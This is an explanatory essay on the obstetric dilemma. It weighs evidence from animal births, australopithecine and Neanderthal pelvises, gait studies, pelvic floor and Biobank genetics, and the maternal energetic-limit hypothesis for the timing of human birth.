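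Some of these species have difficult births for reasons unrelated to large brains or upright walking. Nearly one in ten wild female spotted hyenas is thought to die during her first birth, because the pups have to pass through a long, narrow clitoris. Whales and sea cows have obstructed births even though they lack a complete bony pelvis. In most of the species reviewed, the usual cause of obstruction is a fetus in the wrong position, such as a lamb with a foreleg folded back. Oversized fetuses are also common, particularly among animals that bear large, well-developed young. Calves and lambs get stuck even though the brains of newborn livestock weigh only 0.04% to 0.20% as much as their mothers, compared with about 0.5% for humans.

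Grunstra doesn't use the figures to rank species, because breeders have selected livestock for size, zoo animals are often overfed, and doctors and vets define a difficult birth differently. But the figures do show that natural selection does not eliminate dangerous births. She argues that larger newborns survive better, so selection keeps pushing their size toward the largest that fits through the birth canal. Because size varies from one birth to the next, a few babies will always be too large. The same could happen in any mammal with large young, so the risks of human childbirth alone are not evidence of a special conflict between walking upright and having large brains.

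### Fossil births

Australopithecines provide a better test of how upright walking affected birth, because they walked on two legs long before brains became much larger. Their adult brains averaged between 420 and 459 cubic centimeters, compared with 369 for chimpanzees. If their births were already tight, a very large brain cannot have been the cause.

Only three female australopithecine pelvises are complete enough to reconstruct: that of "Lucy", who lived in Ethiopia about 3.2 million years ago, and those of two later individuals from South Africa. Researchers estimate the size of the newborn's head from adult brain size, and the estimate depends heavily on which living species they use as a guide. The relationship across 27 primate species gives a newborn brain of 166 to 184 grams. A formula based on seven species of monkeys and apes, including humans, gives 157 to 168 grams, and the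 ratio of newborn to adult brain size in people today gives only 111 to 121 grams. By comparison, a newborn chimpanzee's brain weighs about 155 grams.

Frémondière and colleagues scaled a model of a human fetal head to three sizes that cover this range. They simulated gravity pulling each head through seven reconstructions of the three pelvises, for a total of 21 simulated births. They first included only bone, then checked whether the remaining gap would have left room for soft tissue.

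| Newborn brain | What the size assumes | Passed the bones | Passed with soft tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 g | The proportion of adult brain size typical of primates | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 145 g | A value in between | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 110 g | The human proportion | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Researchers concluded that australopithecine newborns must have had brains of about 110 grams and were already helpless. They attribute this to the pelvis, because australopithecine brains were barely larger than a chimpanzee's, so a mother should have had enough energy to grow a bigger fetal brain.

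The result depends on how much room the soft tissue between the baby's skull and the pelvis needs. In women, this tissue compresses to about 9.5 to 12.6 millimeters, which scales down to 7.0 to 10.6 millimeters for australopithecines' smaller bodies. The model's five successful births left gaps of 7.0 to 8.6 millimeters, enough for the lowest estimate, but all five would fail under the highest. Since australopithecines evidently gave birth, a model that comes this close to ruling out even the smallest head may be too strict in general. For example, it assumes that babies came out with the back of the head first and that the joint at the front of the pelvis stayed closed.

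The comparison with the Marseille births has similar problems. Frémondière and colleagues used the hospital data to predict how the fossil births would have gone. None of the six reconstructions was likely to allow a vaginal birth if the newborn's brain weighed 145 or 180 grams. At 110 grams, three were likely to, but with probabilities of only 53% to 63%. Three reconstructions of Lucy's pelvis gave chances of 56%, 16% and 15% at 110 grams, so the result can depend as much on how researchers piece the bones together as on the bones themselves. The hospital sample was also unusual, since doctors had scanned these women's pelvises because of an earlier uterine scar, a breech baby or a suspected tight fit.

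Both studies make it unlikely that australopithecines could easily have delivered babies with 180-gram brains, but they provide much weaker evidence for deciding between 110 and 145 grams. With an adult brain of about 430 grams, a newborn's brain would be roughly a quarter of adult size at 110 grams and a third at 145 grams, which is not far below the chimpanzee proportion. The fossils therefore support an early effect of upright walking on birth, but they do not establish that australopithecine babies were as immature as human ones.

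Researchers also disagree about when birth became hard. The older view is that this happened with *Homo erectus*, when brains grew much larger. In the simulations, it happened at least a million years earlier. Webb and colleagues think that apes and monkeys already shared a constricted birth canal and that there was no single beginning.

### Tight births without helpless babies

A tight fit does not always lead to earlier birth. Squirrel monkeys have a very tight fit, but their newborns, like those of tamarins, are large and fairly capable, weighing 10% to 15% as much as their mothers, compared with 6% for humans.

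The infants fit through the pelvis partly because they are born face first. The mother's ligaments also relax during labor and her hip bones separate temporarily, which increases the area of the inlet by about 30% in baboons and 100% in squirrel monkeys. Doubling the inlet would lower the squirrel monkey's ratio from 1.92 to just under 1. Even so, in one captive colony 16% of infants were stillborn and 34% died within 100 days of birth. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues suggest that selection favored large newborns in these species despite the danger, because those that survive birth do better afterwards.

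Humans can't make as much use of either solution. A heavy body that stands upright puts more strain on the joint at the front of the pelvis, which may be why the joint opens so little. Upright posture has also moved the joint between skull and spine forward, so a human baby cannot easily tilt its head back far enough to come out face first. The bones of its skull can shift during labor, but this hardly reduces the width of the head. A fit that squirrel monkeys can tolerate might therefore have limited the size of human newborns. Tight births in other primates show that a tight fit can arise without upright walking and need not lead to early birth. They do not show that it had no effect on humans, so they do not refute the second premise.

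The other difference is the size of the adult brain. Large brains develop more slowly, so a squirrel monkey's brain can be well developed by the time its head barely fits, while a human newborn whose head fits just as closely will have much more brain development left. Chimpanzees and macaques show the same pattern. Macaques have the tighter fit by the inlet measurements, yet Webb and colleagues cite evidence that the larger-brained chimpanzees are less neurologically mature at birth than monkeys. In this comparison, lower maturity at birth is associated with a larger brain rather than a tighter canal, although the comparison would be weaker if Webb's team is right about how tight chimpanzee births are.

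The birth canal may limit the size of a newborn's head, but how undeveloped the baby is at that size depends mostly on how large its brain will become and how slowly that brain will grow. This limit is not necessarily fixed, since natural selection could in principle have widened the canal.

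## What keeps the birth canal from becoming wider

Obstructed labor kills mothers and babies. In Ethiopia, it accounts for about one in seven maternal deaths, according to *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm*. Natural selection should therefore favor wider birth canals. If the canal could have widened without any disadvantage, it would have done so as newborns' heads evolved to be larger, and no baby would have needed to be born early to fit through it. The second premise therefore depends on a wider canal having some disadvantage that outweighs the benefit of easier births.

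The traditional explanation is that a wider birth canal would make walking less efficient. Several biologists now think that weaker support for the organs above the canal would be a more important disadvantage.

### The hip as a lever

With every step, a walker stands for a moment on one leg. The hip joint of that leg lies to one side of the body's midline, so the body's weight tends to tip the pelvis down on the unsupported side. The hip abductors, muscles that run from the outside of the pelvis to the top of the thigh bone, pull the other way and keep the pelvis level. The hip works like a seesaw with the joint as its pivot. Body weight presses down on one arm and the muscles pull down on the other:

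- muscle force = force from the ground × R ÷ r

R is the distance from the hip joint to the line of the force from the ground, and r is the distance from the joint to the line of the muscles' pull. Anatomists traditionally took R to be half the distance between the hip joints, as if the force always ran straight up the middle of the body.

In a sample of young women, half the distance between the hip joints (R) averaged 8.8 centimeters and the muscles' lever arm (r) averaged 5.2, so by this model the muscles have to pull with 1.7 times the force from the ground. Moving the joints two centimeters further apart would increase R to 9.8 centimeters and the pull by 11%. Muscles use more energy when they pull harder, so walking with a wider pelvis should take more energy.

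### What a wide pelvis costs a walker

These measurements come from Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), who tested the prediction in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*. They measured how much oxygen 41 recreational runners, aged 20 to 35, used while walking and running on a treadmill. They also took MRI scans of 26 of the runners, filmed their movements and recorded the force of their footsteps with a plate in the floor, so they could calculate R during a real stride instead of assuming it.

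The distance between a person's hip joints explained about 2% of the variation in the energy used for walking and less than 1% for running. It also poorly predicted R, the distance from the hip joint to the line of the force from the ground. In walking women, R averaged 5.5 centimeters, far less than the 8.8 that the traditional model assumes, and it varied considerably from person to person. This is because a moving body sways and accelerates, so the force does not simply run up the midline.

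Warrener and colleagues estimated that the hip abductors used 35% more energy in women than in men, mainly because r is shorter in women. But these muscles account for only about 6% of the energy of walking, so the difference adds about 2% to the total. Women used 2.19 joules per kilogram per meter when walking and men used 2.14, which is not a significant difference.

The scans also undermined the assumption that a wider birth canal pushes the hip joints apart. The outlet was 1.5 centimeters wider in women than in men, yet the distance between the hip joints was almost the same, at 17.6 centimeters in women and 17.2 in men. Men have larger ball joints at the top of the thigh bone, which moves the center of each joint outward.

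Defenders of the obstetric dilemma reasonably reply that the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase in energy use with wider hips. The best-fitting line through the walking data shows energy use rising by about 3% for each extra centimeter between the hip joints, but the data are so scattered that this could easily be chance. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* cites a reanalysis of the same data in which energy use rose weakly with hip width among the women. It also reanalyzes a computer model of 23 women's walking and finds a weak but significant rise in the energy used by the hip abductors. Selection may already have removed the pelvis shapes that make walking hardest, and a study of recreational runners would exclude many of the difficult shapes that remain.

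Simulations avoid this problem because they can test pelvises wider than any found in living people. University of Vienna's *Rethinking the obstetrical dilemma* (2026), a press release on work led by Katya Stansfield, reports that changing pelvic width by 20% alters the total energy used in walking by only about 1%. Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, modeled ten adults and moved the hip joints in the models up to 40% further apart. The abductors worked harder, but other muscles, including those on the inside of the thigh, worked less. The total stayed within the range of normal variation between people. The simulated walkers kept their original gait, but real people might adjust theirs and use less energy.

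By a rough calculation, a human baby born with 40% of its adult brain size, as a chimpanzee is, would have a brain weighing about 520 grams instead of 325. If its head kept the same shape, it would be about 17% wider, which adds 1.6 centimeters to a width of 9.5. Moving the hip joints apart by the same 1.6 centimeters would increase the distance between them by 9%. By the Vienna figures, walking would then take about half a percent more energy. A woman of 61 kilograms who walks five kilometers a day uses roughly 160 kilocalories doing so, and with the wider pelvis she would use less than one kilocalorie more. Heavy loads and rough ground would increase the difference, but the energy saved by a narrower pelvis still seems too small to outweigh the danger of obstructed labor.

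But muscle fatigue may matter more than total energy use. In the Vienna simulations, the same 20% increase in width made the hip abductors do about 10% more work. Stansfield suggests that these muscles would tire sooner on long journeys, even if the body as a whole used hardly any more energy. If so, a version of the traditional explanation could still be right, but nobody has yet shown that women with wider hips tire faster or that this affected how many children they raised.

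Warrener and colleagues also considered injury and speed. In high-risk sports, female athletes suffer certain knee injuries four to six times as often as men, but the leg angle that a wide pelvis produces when standing does not predict the load on the knee during movement or who gets injured. Top speed depends mostly on how hard a runner can push against the ground. *The evolution of the human pelvis* (Gruss and Schmitt, 2015) describes how early upright walkers kept a wide pelvis for three to four million years, but the fossil record doesn't settle the matter either, because a pelvis alone doesn't show how efficiently its owner walked.

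### The pelvic floor

The pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle and connective tissue that closes the bottom of the pelvis, supports the bladder, womb and bowel. Upright posture increases its load because the organs, and during pregnancy the fetus, press down on it. When it fails, organs can sink into or out of the vagina (prolapse), or a woman may lose control of her bladder or bowels.

A larger opening is harder to close because each centimeter of the tissue around its rim has to hold up more load. The total load on the sheet is the pressure from above multiplied by the area of the opening. Widening the opening by 17% in every direction, as in the example above, increases the area by 37% but the length of the rim by only 17%, so each centimeter of rim has to carry about 17% more. A real pelvic floor is more complicated than a flat sheet, but detailed models show a similar effect. *The variation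 in shape and thickness of the pelvic floor musculature* (Stansfield, Mitteroecker and colleagues, 2022) cites modeling in which the muscles moved further and came under more stress and strain when the canal was larger. A thicker, stiffer floor would give better support, but the floor also has to stretch enough to let a baby through.

Clinical studies have linked larger canals to prolapse and incontinence, even among younger women and women who have never given birth. Because birth damages the pelvic floor, it could otherwise confuse the comparison. There is also some evidence that the pelvis responds to the weight it carries. In *Assessing the role of the pelvic canal in supporting the gut*, the pelvis's bony spines projected further into the middle of the canal in women with larger guts. This narrows the baby's path but gives the muscles more support.

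The size of the effect is less certain. The KLI, an Austrian research institute, describes a 2026 review by Barbara Fischer and Stansfield as showing a strong association between wide birth canals and pelvic floor disorders. *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, which both of them helped write, calls the dimensions of the pelvis only a minor risk factor. Age and the number of births also affect the risk, and natural selection has little effect on disorders that appear after a woman has had her last child. Pelvic floor disorders could have kept the canal narrow only if they often came early enough to prevent later births or endanger the mother. That is plausible without modern medicine, but nobody has measured it in the kind of society humans evolved in.

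### Heat and childhood nutrition

Hot climates may limit the width of the hips without limiting the size of the birth canal very much. A narrow trunk sheds heat more easily, which might explain why people near the equator tend to have narrower hips. But Warrener and colleagues point out that in small-bodied populations the lower birth canal is deeper from front to back, which makes up for some of the lost width. Researchers also disagree about how much climate has shaped the pelvis once they account for each population's ancestry.

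Girls who are malnourished or lack vitamin D in childhood can grow up with a smaller pelvis. If food becomes plentiful by the time they are pregnant, their babies may grow too large for it. Warrener and colleagues cite a comparison in which the head was too big for the pelvis in 6% of births of babies over four kilograms and 2.1% of births of smaller babies. Pelvic shape partly offsets short stature, since *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* finds that shorter women have relatively more room between the bones of the lower pelvis. Nutrition cannot explain why the canal did not evolve to be wider, but it may make births harder today than they were for past hunter-gatherers.

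### Evidence from 31,115 scans

Most studies of the pelvis have included a few hundred people at most and have looked at either walking or birth. In *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (*Science*, April 2025), Xu, Kun and colleagues examined walking, pelvic floor disorders and birth together, using body scans and DNA from 31,115 people of white British ancestry in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. A computer model trained on 293 hand-marked images located 17 points on each pelvis, and the researchers used these points to calculate seven measurements. Three of these describe the birth canal: the width of the inlet, a diagonal length across it, and the angle beneath the joint at the front of the pelvis.

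Genetic differences accounted for 32% to 48% of the variation in the seven measurements, so natural selection has ample genetic variation to act on. Xu and colleagues found 180 places in the genome that affect these measurements. They then compared people's pelvic measurements with their health records and questionnaire answers. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in people with larger canals, and a ratio below 1 means that it was less common.

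| Outcome | Birth canal measurement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Faster walking pace, as people reported it themselves | Angle at the front | 0.92 |
| Faster walking pace, as people reported it themselves | Diagonal length of the inlet | 0.96 |
| Back pain | Angle at the front | 0.87 |
| Osteoarthritis of the knee | Angle at the front | 0.83 |
| Osteoarthritis of the hip | Angle at the front | 1.27 |
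| Prolapse, in women | Width of the inlet | 1.21 |
| Incontinence, in women | Width of the inlet | 1.14 |

People with larger canals walked slightly more slowly, which fits the traditional hypothesis, but they also had less back pain and healthier knees, so the overall effect on movement is mixed. The study also did not measure walking efficiency, which is different from pace. The results for the pelvic floor are more consistent, although the association with incontinence narrowly missed significance after Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. As a check, they calculated genetic scores for about 200,000 other women. Women whose genes predicted a wider inlet had slightly more prolapse and incontinence, with odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.03.

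Emergency caesarean sections are a better indicator of a tight fit than planned ones, many of which are done for other reasons. Women whose genes predicted a narrower canal had more emergency caesareans. In Finnish data, genes for a narrower canal also overlapped with genes for labor obstructed by the mother's pelvis (a genetic correlation of −0.4 with canal size), but not with genes for labor obstructed by the baby's position, as expected if canal size is responsible. Selection could therefore act in opposite directions, favoring wider canals for birth and narrower ones for the pelvic floor.

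Xu and colleagues also found that people with genes for a wide inlet tend to have genes for a wide head, though the correlation is weak (0.22). A large-headed baby is therefore somewhat more likely than other babies to have a mother with a wide inlet.

Xu and colleagues found no association between any pelvic measurement and the length of pregnancy, which counts against the idea that a narrow canal makes an individual mother give birth earlier. The result is weaker evidence about the species as a whole, because evolution could have set one typical length of pregnancy for all women to suit the average canal.

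The study is also limited because its participants were between 40 and 80 years old, and their pelvises may have changed since they had children. The scans are flat images taken from the front, so they show width better than the front-to-back depth that mattered most in the Marseille births.

### Neanderthal pelvises

Neanderthals had large-brained babies like ours, but their hips were built differently, so studying them is a way to separate the demands of birth from those of walking. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* (2026), Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues digitally reconstructed two nearly complete Neanderthal pelvises, one from a young woman found in Spain and the other from an infant of about eighteen months found in Syria. They compared the woman's pelvis with those of another Neanderthal woman, a Neanderthal man and 112 modern people scanned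 in hospitals.

The birth canal was larger in the Neanderthal women than in the man at the inlet, middle and outlet, and the difference was about the same as between women and men today. The rest of the pelvis clearly differed from that of people today. It was wide from side to side and short from front to back, and the muscles that swing the thigh forward and backward had shorter levers. The infant's pelvis already had the Neanderthal shape, so that shape developed early in life. Zollikofer and colleagues infer that for several hundred thousand years the size of the canal has mainly reflected a compromise between birth and the pelvic floor, and that walking has mattered less. They found no sign that the pelvis was an adaptation to cold.

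The Neanderthal hip also shows that evolution can move the hip joints further apart without the loss of leverage that the lever model predicts. Neanderthals' hip joints were further apart than ours, which lengthened R. But the upper end of the thigh bone stuck out further to the side and lengthened r in proportion, so their hip abductors had about the same mechanical advantage as ours.

The same result weakens the argument against walking as a constraint. The traditional hypothesis is about the abductors' leverage, which did not differ between the two species, although the levers for swinging the leg did. A defender of the hypothesis could say that selection preserved the abductors' leverage because walking depended on it. The evidence for the pelvic floor is also indirect, since soft tissue does not fossilize and other causes could have kept canal size the same. The comparison includes only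 three adults, one of them male, so it can support the pelvic floor hypothesis but can't establish it.

### Why obstructed births persist

None of the proposed disadvantages of a wider canal looks large. A small disadvantage can still keep the canal narrow, according to the cliff-edge model that Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues published in 2016. Larger newborns survive better, and narrower canals support the organs better, so fitness (the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect) rises slowly as the fit gets tighter. Once the head is too big to pass, fitness drops sharply. Grunstra explains that an individual's fitness is highest just before this drop. But if the average birth were at that point, normal variation in heads and canals would mean that the head was too big to pass in about half of births.

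To put this into numbers, let D be the size of the head minus the size of the canal, so that D is negative when there is room to spare. Measure D in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and suppose that it follows a bell curve. The simplest fitness function with a slow rise and a sudden drop is then:

- if D is zero or less, fitness = 1 + 0.05 × D
- if D is more than zero, fitness = 0

The 0.05 is an invented figure. It means that each standard deviation of spare room reduces a baby's fitness by 5% of its value at the edge. The next table shows the average fitness of populations whose typical birth is one, two or three standard deviations from the edge.

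| Spare room in the average birth | Births obstructed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 0.787 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.877 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.849 |

The population with almost no obstructed births does worse than the one that loses 2.3% of them, because every birth in it loses some of the advantage of a tight fit. The optimum is at 2.05 standard deviations, with 2.0% of births obstructed. Selection will hold the population there by favoring tighter births if the average fit becomes looser, and looser ones if it becomes tighter and more births are obstructed. Deaths can therefore continue at a steady rate as long as conditions stay the same, even though the advantage of a tight fit is slight.

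The model shows that such a balance is possible, but *There is an obstetrical dilemma* acknowledges that direct observation has not confirmed it. The predicted rate depends heavily on numbers that are hard to measure. If an obstructed birth reduced fitness by half instead of to zero, for instance because a midwife saved some mothers and babies, the optimal share of obstructed births would rise from 2.0% to 4.5%. Doubling the advantage of a tight fit would have the same effect. Because the prediction can vary this much, a match with a real rate of obstruction is not strong evidence for the model.

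The model also assumes a sharp size cutoff for obstruction, but babies whose heads would fit can still get stuck because of their position. It leaves out the genetic correlation between head and canal size, which reduces the number of mismatches. In the example, shrinking the spread of D by a fifth would lower the share of obstructed births to about 1.6%. The assumption of steady conditions is doubtful too, because nutrition has a large effect on both the pelvis and the baby. Warrener and colleagues note that data on births among hunter-gatherers would help show whether today's rates are typical of the past.

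A more basic limitation is that the model cannot explain why a wide canal is a disadvantage. If larger babies did better and a wider canal had no drawbacks, selection could enlarge both, and babies would no longer come close to being too large for the canal. The drawback that prevents this has to come from outside the model, and an effect on the pelvic floor is the best-supported candidate. The model does show that the drawback could be far smaller than the danger of obstructed labor and still stop the canal from widening, because it affects every woman with a wide canal, while obstruction affects only a few births.

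### What the two sides are arguing about

In *There is no "obstetrical dilemma"*, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argues that the hypothesis should be abandoned. She recalls in Discover's *Scientists Debate Why Childbirth Is So Brutal* that she looked for evidence for it and found none. She mainly disputes Washburn's original account of walking and early birth, and explains the timing of birth by the energetic-limit hypothesis instead. Warrener's experiment removed much of the support for the walking half of that account. Her 2015 paper drew a more cautious conclusion than Dunsworth's, saying only that this aspect of the model needed reconsidering, and accepted that the fit between head and pelvis is tight.

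Martin Haeusler, Nicole Grunstra, Mitteroecker and others defend a broader hypothesis in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*. They argue that birth favors a larger canal while several other pressures favor a smaller one, among them the pelvic floor, heat balance and perhaps walking. Evidence that a wide pelvis doesn't impair walking therefore does little to weaken this hypothesis. In a 2025 comment on the Biobank study for Science Media Centre Spain, Grunstra similarly said that tests of the dilemma had long focused mainly on the supposed effect of a wide pelvis on walking.

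Researchers disagree about why women's pelvises differ from men's. Women have larger pelvic canals than men in every population studied so far, despite being smaller overall, and among primates the difference between the sexes is greater in species with relatively large newborns. Defenders of the obstetric dilemma take this as evidence that selection shaped the female pelvis for birth. Dunsworth has suggested that women's canals grow wider because of the size of their pelvic organs and their higher levels of certain hormones. Her opponents answer that there could still be an evolutionary reason for the pelvis to develop this way. The Biobank data give them some support, because the angle at the front of the pelvis has a partly different genetic basis in men and women. Xu and colleagues did not find this for arm, leg or torso length.

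Dunsworth and others worry that describing the female pelvis as a flawed compromise encourages unnecessary interventions in childbirth. Defenders of the obstetric dilemma share this concern but reply that compromises are normal in evolution and do not make a body defective.

The two sides are much closer about early birth. Haeusler, Grunstra and their colleagues accept that human pregnancy is not short for a primate, and maintain only that the baby's need to fit through the canal was probably one of several influences on when birth happens. *Humans as inverted bats* adds that some of the competing explanations answer different questions, since a limit on the mother's energy could determine when labor begins while selection on the pelvis explains why the canal is narrow.

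The revised hypothesis is not enough to establish the second premise. There is fairly good evidence that a canal that cannot easily widen restricts the size of a newborn's head. But to cause babies to be born early, the canal must also be what stops pregnancy from continuing. If the mother could not have sustained a longer pregnancy anyway, a wider canal would have made birth safer without making it later.

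## The mother's energy budget as the limit on pregnancy

A pregnant woman supplies all the energy her fetus uses, and the fetus needs more as it grows. According to the energetic-limit hypothesis, the main rival to the obstetric dilemma, birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can keep supplying. *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) named this hypothesis EGG, for "energetics of gestation and growth".

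### What a body can keep up for months

Basal metabolic rate is the rate at which a body uses energy when it is awake but fasting, warm and lying still. For a woman of about 60 kilograms, it is roughly 1,400 kilocalories a day. A person's metabolic scope is their total daily energy use divided by this rate, which allows comparisons between people of different sizes. If this woman uses 2,800 kilocalories a day, her scope is 2.

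Sustained metabolic scope is the level a body can maintain without running down its reserves. Dunsworth and colleagues took the maximum for most people to be between 2.0 and 2.5. Scope can go much higher for a short time. Tour de France cyclists, for example, keep up a scope of 4 to 5 for about three weeks.

### How demand meets supply at nine months

Their argument has five steps:

1. A fetus needs energy both to build new tissue and to maintain the tissue it has, so its demand rises more and more steeply.
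2. The mother's energy use rises too, and reaches about twice her basal rate by the sixth month.
3. It then levels off, because she is close to the most she can sustain.
4. By nine months, the fetus is about to push her needs past 2.1 times her basal rate. Even one more month would probably take more than she could supply.
5. She gives birth instead. The baby grows more slowly than it would have at the fetal pace, so she can feed it without going past the same ceiling.

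The figures for mothers come from a study that followed 12 British women from before pregnancy to week 36. The totals below, from *Take it to the limit*, combine the energy the women burned with the energy they stored in new tissue. The last column shows each total divided by the women's average basal rate before pregnancy, 1,446 kilocalories a day.

| Week of pregnancy | Energy needed (kilocalories a day) | Metabolic scope |
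|---|---|---|
| Before pregnancy | 2,275 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 2,379 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 2,561 | 1.77 |
| 18 | 2,666 | 1.84 |
| 24 | 2,834 | 1.96 |
| 30 | 2,891 | 2.00 |
| 36 | 2,903 | 2.01 |

Between weeks 24 and 36, when the fetus puts on most of its weight, the total rose by only 69 kilocalories a day.

Dunsworth and colleagues also compared pregnancy across 21 primate species. Human pregnancy is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of a woman's weight, and among the great apes only orangutans have a longer pregnancy for their size. A newborn human's brain is 47% larger than a newborn gorilla's, and its body weighs twice as much. The researchers concluded that human mothers invest more in pregnancy than other apes do.

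They argued that the pelvis could also have made room for a more developed baby. They estimated that if human newborns had the same share of their adult brain size as newborn chimpanzees, their brains would be 640 cubic centimeters and their heads 11 to 12 centimeters across, less than 3 centimeters wider than a typical newborn's. Some women today have pelvises that much wider than average. The real difference is probably closer to 1.6 centimeters, the figure for a 520-gram brain. The 640 cubic centimeter figure assumes an unusually large adult brain, and the comparison allows for skull and skin in the larger head but not in the typical one.

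### Ellison's metabolic crossover

The hypothesis grew out of a 2001 proposal by Peter Ellison, a Harvard anthropologist who later worked on the 2012 paper, that labor begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. He thought that late in pregnancy the placenta could not pass on fatty acids fast enough for the growing brain and the fat reserves a newborn needs. The fetus would begin to starve and release the stress hormone cortisol, which would set off contractions. After birth, milk would feed it more efficiently.

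In Scientific American's *How to Apply an Evolutionary Hypothesis about Gestation to Your Pregnancy*, Holly Dunsworth lists some of Ellison's evidence. Pregnancy is shorter in mothers with little body fat and a low metabolic rate, and mothers at high altitude may give birth earlier. Women who eat more during pregnancy have larger babies and fewer preterm births. These findings fit the idea of a crossover. But poor nutrition and thin air affect pregnancy in many ways, so early birth in these conditions does not show that a shortage of energy normally starts labor.

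The hormonal part of Ellison's idea has held up poorly. It drew on studies of sheep, whose fetal cortisol surges before birth. *Take it to the limit* reports no such dramatic surge in humans. The mother's cortisol level is also more than ten times the fetus's, and much of her cortisol crosses the placenta, so a rise in fetal cortisol doesn't necessarily mean the fetus is starving. Fatty acids also cross the placenta quickly. No complete explanation has replaced Ellison's, and *Association Between First-Trimester Serum PAPP-A and Free β-hCG Levels and Gestational Duration* describes the timing of labor as poorly understood, giving a natural range of 259 to 294 days. Pregnancy length varies considerably even after fertility treatment, when doctors know the date of conception.

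Ellison sought to explain when an individual woman goes into labor. Dunsworth and her colleagues extended his idea to differences between species, proposing that the mother's metabolism limits how long pregnancy can evolve to last. They predict that no species will exceed its metabolic limit during pregnancy. The extended version does not depend on cortisol, since natural selection could have favored any signal that starts labor before mothers reach the limit. Dunsworth warns readers against using it to explain why their own baby came nine days late. But she told Knowable Magazine in 2018 that birth begins when the mother can no longer support the growing fetus, which is also a claim about individual women.

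### One more month in numbers

The British women's figures make it possible to estimate what an extra month of pregnancy would take. A ceiling of 2.1 times their basal rate is 3,037 kilocalories a day, which is 134 more than the 2,903 they needed at week 36. A fetus needs about 383 kilocalories a day at that stage. If the mother's other needs stayed the same, the fetus's needs could rise by 35%, to 517, before she reached the ceiling.

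Whether that happens by week 44 depends on how fast the fetus grows. The figures in *Take it to the limit* imply that each gram of growth takes about 5.7 kilocalories. Maintaining the fetus's body takes another 218 kilocalories a day at 3.3 kilograms and 354 at 4.9 kilograms. The table applies these figures to a baby that weighs 3.3 kilograms at week 40 and stays in the womb for four more weeks.

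| Growth after week 40 | Weight at week 44 | Fetus needs (kilocalories a day) | Mother needs (kilocalories a day) | Mother's scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 grams a day | 3.7 kg | 330 | 2,850 | 1.97 |
| 30 grams a day | 4.2 kg | 460 | 2,980 | 2.06 |
| 45 grams a day | 4.6 kg | 590 | 3,110 | 2.15 |

The slowest fetal growth rate comes from comparing the source's average weights at week 36 and at birth. Those averages come from different groups of babies, so the real rate may be higher. A healthy newborn gains roughly 30 grams a day. The mother would reach her energy ceiling only if the fetus gained about 37 grams a day, so the claim that she couldn't sustain another month of pregnancy depends on fetal growth continuing to accelerate. Dunsworth and colleagues assumed this acceleration when they extended their curve beyond nine months, but energy needs measured just after birth suggest a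 straighter line.

For a human baby to be born with the same share of its adult brain size as a newborn chimpanzee, it would have to stay in the womb for about seven more months, and it would then weigh around 8 kilograms. Extending the same figures that far gives the mother an energy use of roughly 2.2 times her basal rate, before counting the effort of carrying the extra weight. This would exceed a ceiling of 2.1 times the basal rate, but not one of 2.5 times.

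### How high the ceiling is

Herman Pontzer, another author of the 2012 paper, has since helped to measure the ceiling in athletes. Thurber, Dugas and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure*, studied six people who set out to cross the United States on foot, covering about a marathon a day, six days a week. Three of them had their resting metabolism measured at both ends of the 20-week race, and their average scope fell from 3.8 in the first week to 2.8 in the last. The team combined these results with data from triathlons, cycling and arctic treks, and found that the longer an effort lasts, the lower the scope people can maintain:

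- maximum scope = 8.78 − 2.73 × log₁₀(days)

The formula gives 8.8 for one day and 3.3 for 100 days. Over the 280 days of a pregnancy it gives 2.1, the same ceiling as in the 2012 paper. But Thurber and colleagues think the real curve levels off at about 2.5, which the formula reaches after 200 days.

They suggest that digestion sets this limit. In studies of endurance athletes and of volunteers who deliberately overate, people seemed able to absorb energy at an average of only about 2.4 times their basal metabolic rate. An athlete can burn more than that for a while by losing weight. A pregnant woman has to gain weight, so a limit on how much energy she can absorb might restrict her more.

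Pregnancy peaks at a scope of about 2.2 in their data, which they say might limit its length. However, pregnancy was one of the activities they used to look for the curve, so its position near the curve is not independent evidence that pregnant women are at their limit.

A study of highly trained athletes supports a general ceiling near 2.5 times the basal rate. Best, Sadhir and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling*, estimated the energy use of 12 men and two women from measurements and training records. The athletes averaged 2.43 times their basal rate over their hardest 30 weeks and 2.39 over a year. Four exceeded 2.5, and the highest reached 2.74. If the same ceiling applied to the British mothers, they would still have had about 700 kilocalories a day to spare at week 36. The hypothesis can therefore explain birth at nine months only if pregnant women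 have a lower ceiling than athletes, which results from athletes cannot show.

### Women who go past the limit

The most direct test is to measure more pregnant women. *Take it to the limit* combined 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries, including the 12 British women. Martin Haeusler, a co-author, also defends the obstetric dilemma.

On average, energy use rose steadily to the end of pregnancy, and only two studies besides the British one showed anything like a plateau. Average scope late in pregnancy ranged from about 1.8 to 2.4 across studies. In four studies it passed 2.1 by week 36, and the largest of these, with 63 American women, found 2.19. Yet the length of pregnancy varied little. Twelve Dutch women reached only 1.86 at week 34, so they should have been able to continue well past their due dates, but only one gave birth unusually late.

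Some of these figures are weak. The highest Gambian value, 2.33, comes from comparing six pregnant women with a different group who were not pregnant. Two studies lacked measurements from before pregnancy, so the analysis used averages from other countries. None of the four studies above 2.1 reported preterm births, but this is less informative because one American team had excluded five women for giving birth early. A defender could also say that each woman has her own ceiling. That may be true, but to test it, researchers would have to measure how much energy each woman could sustain, not just how much she used.

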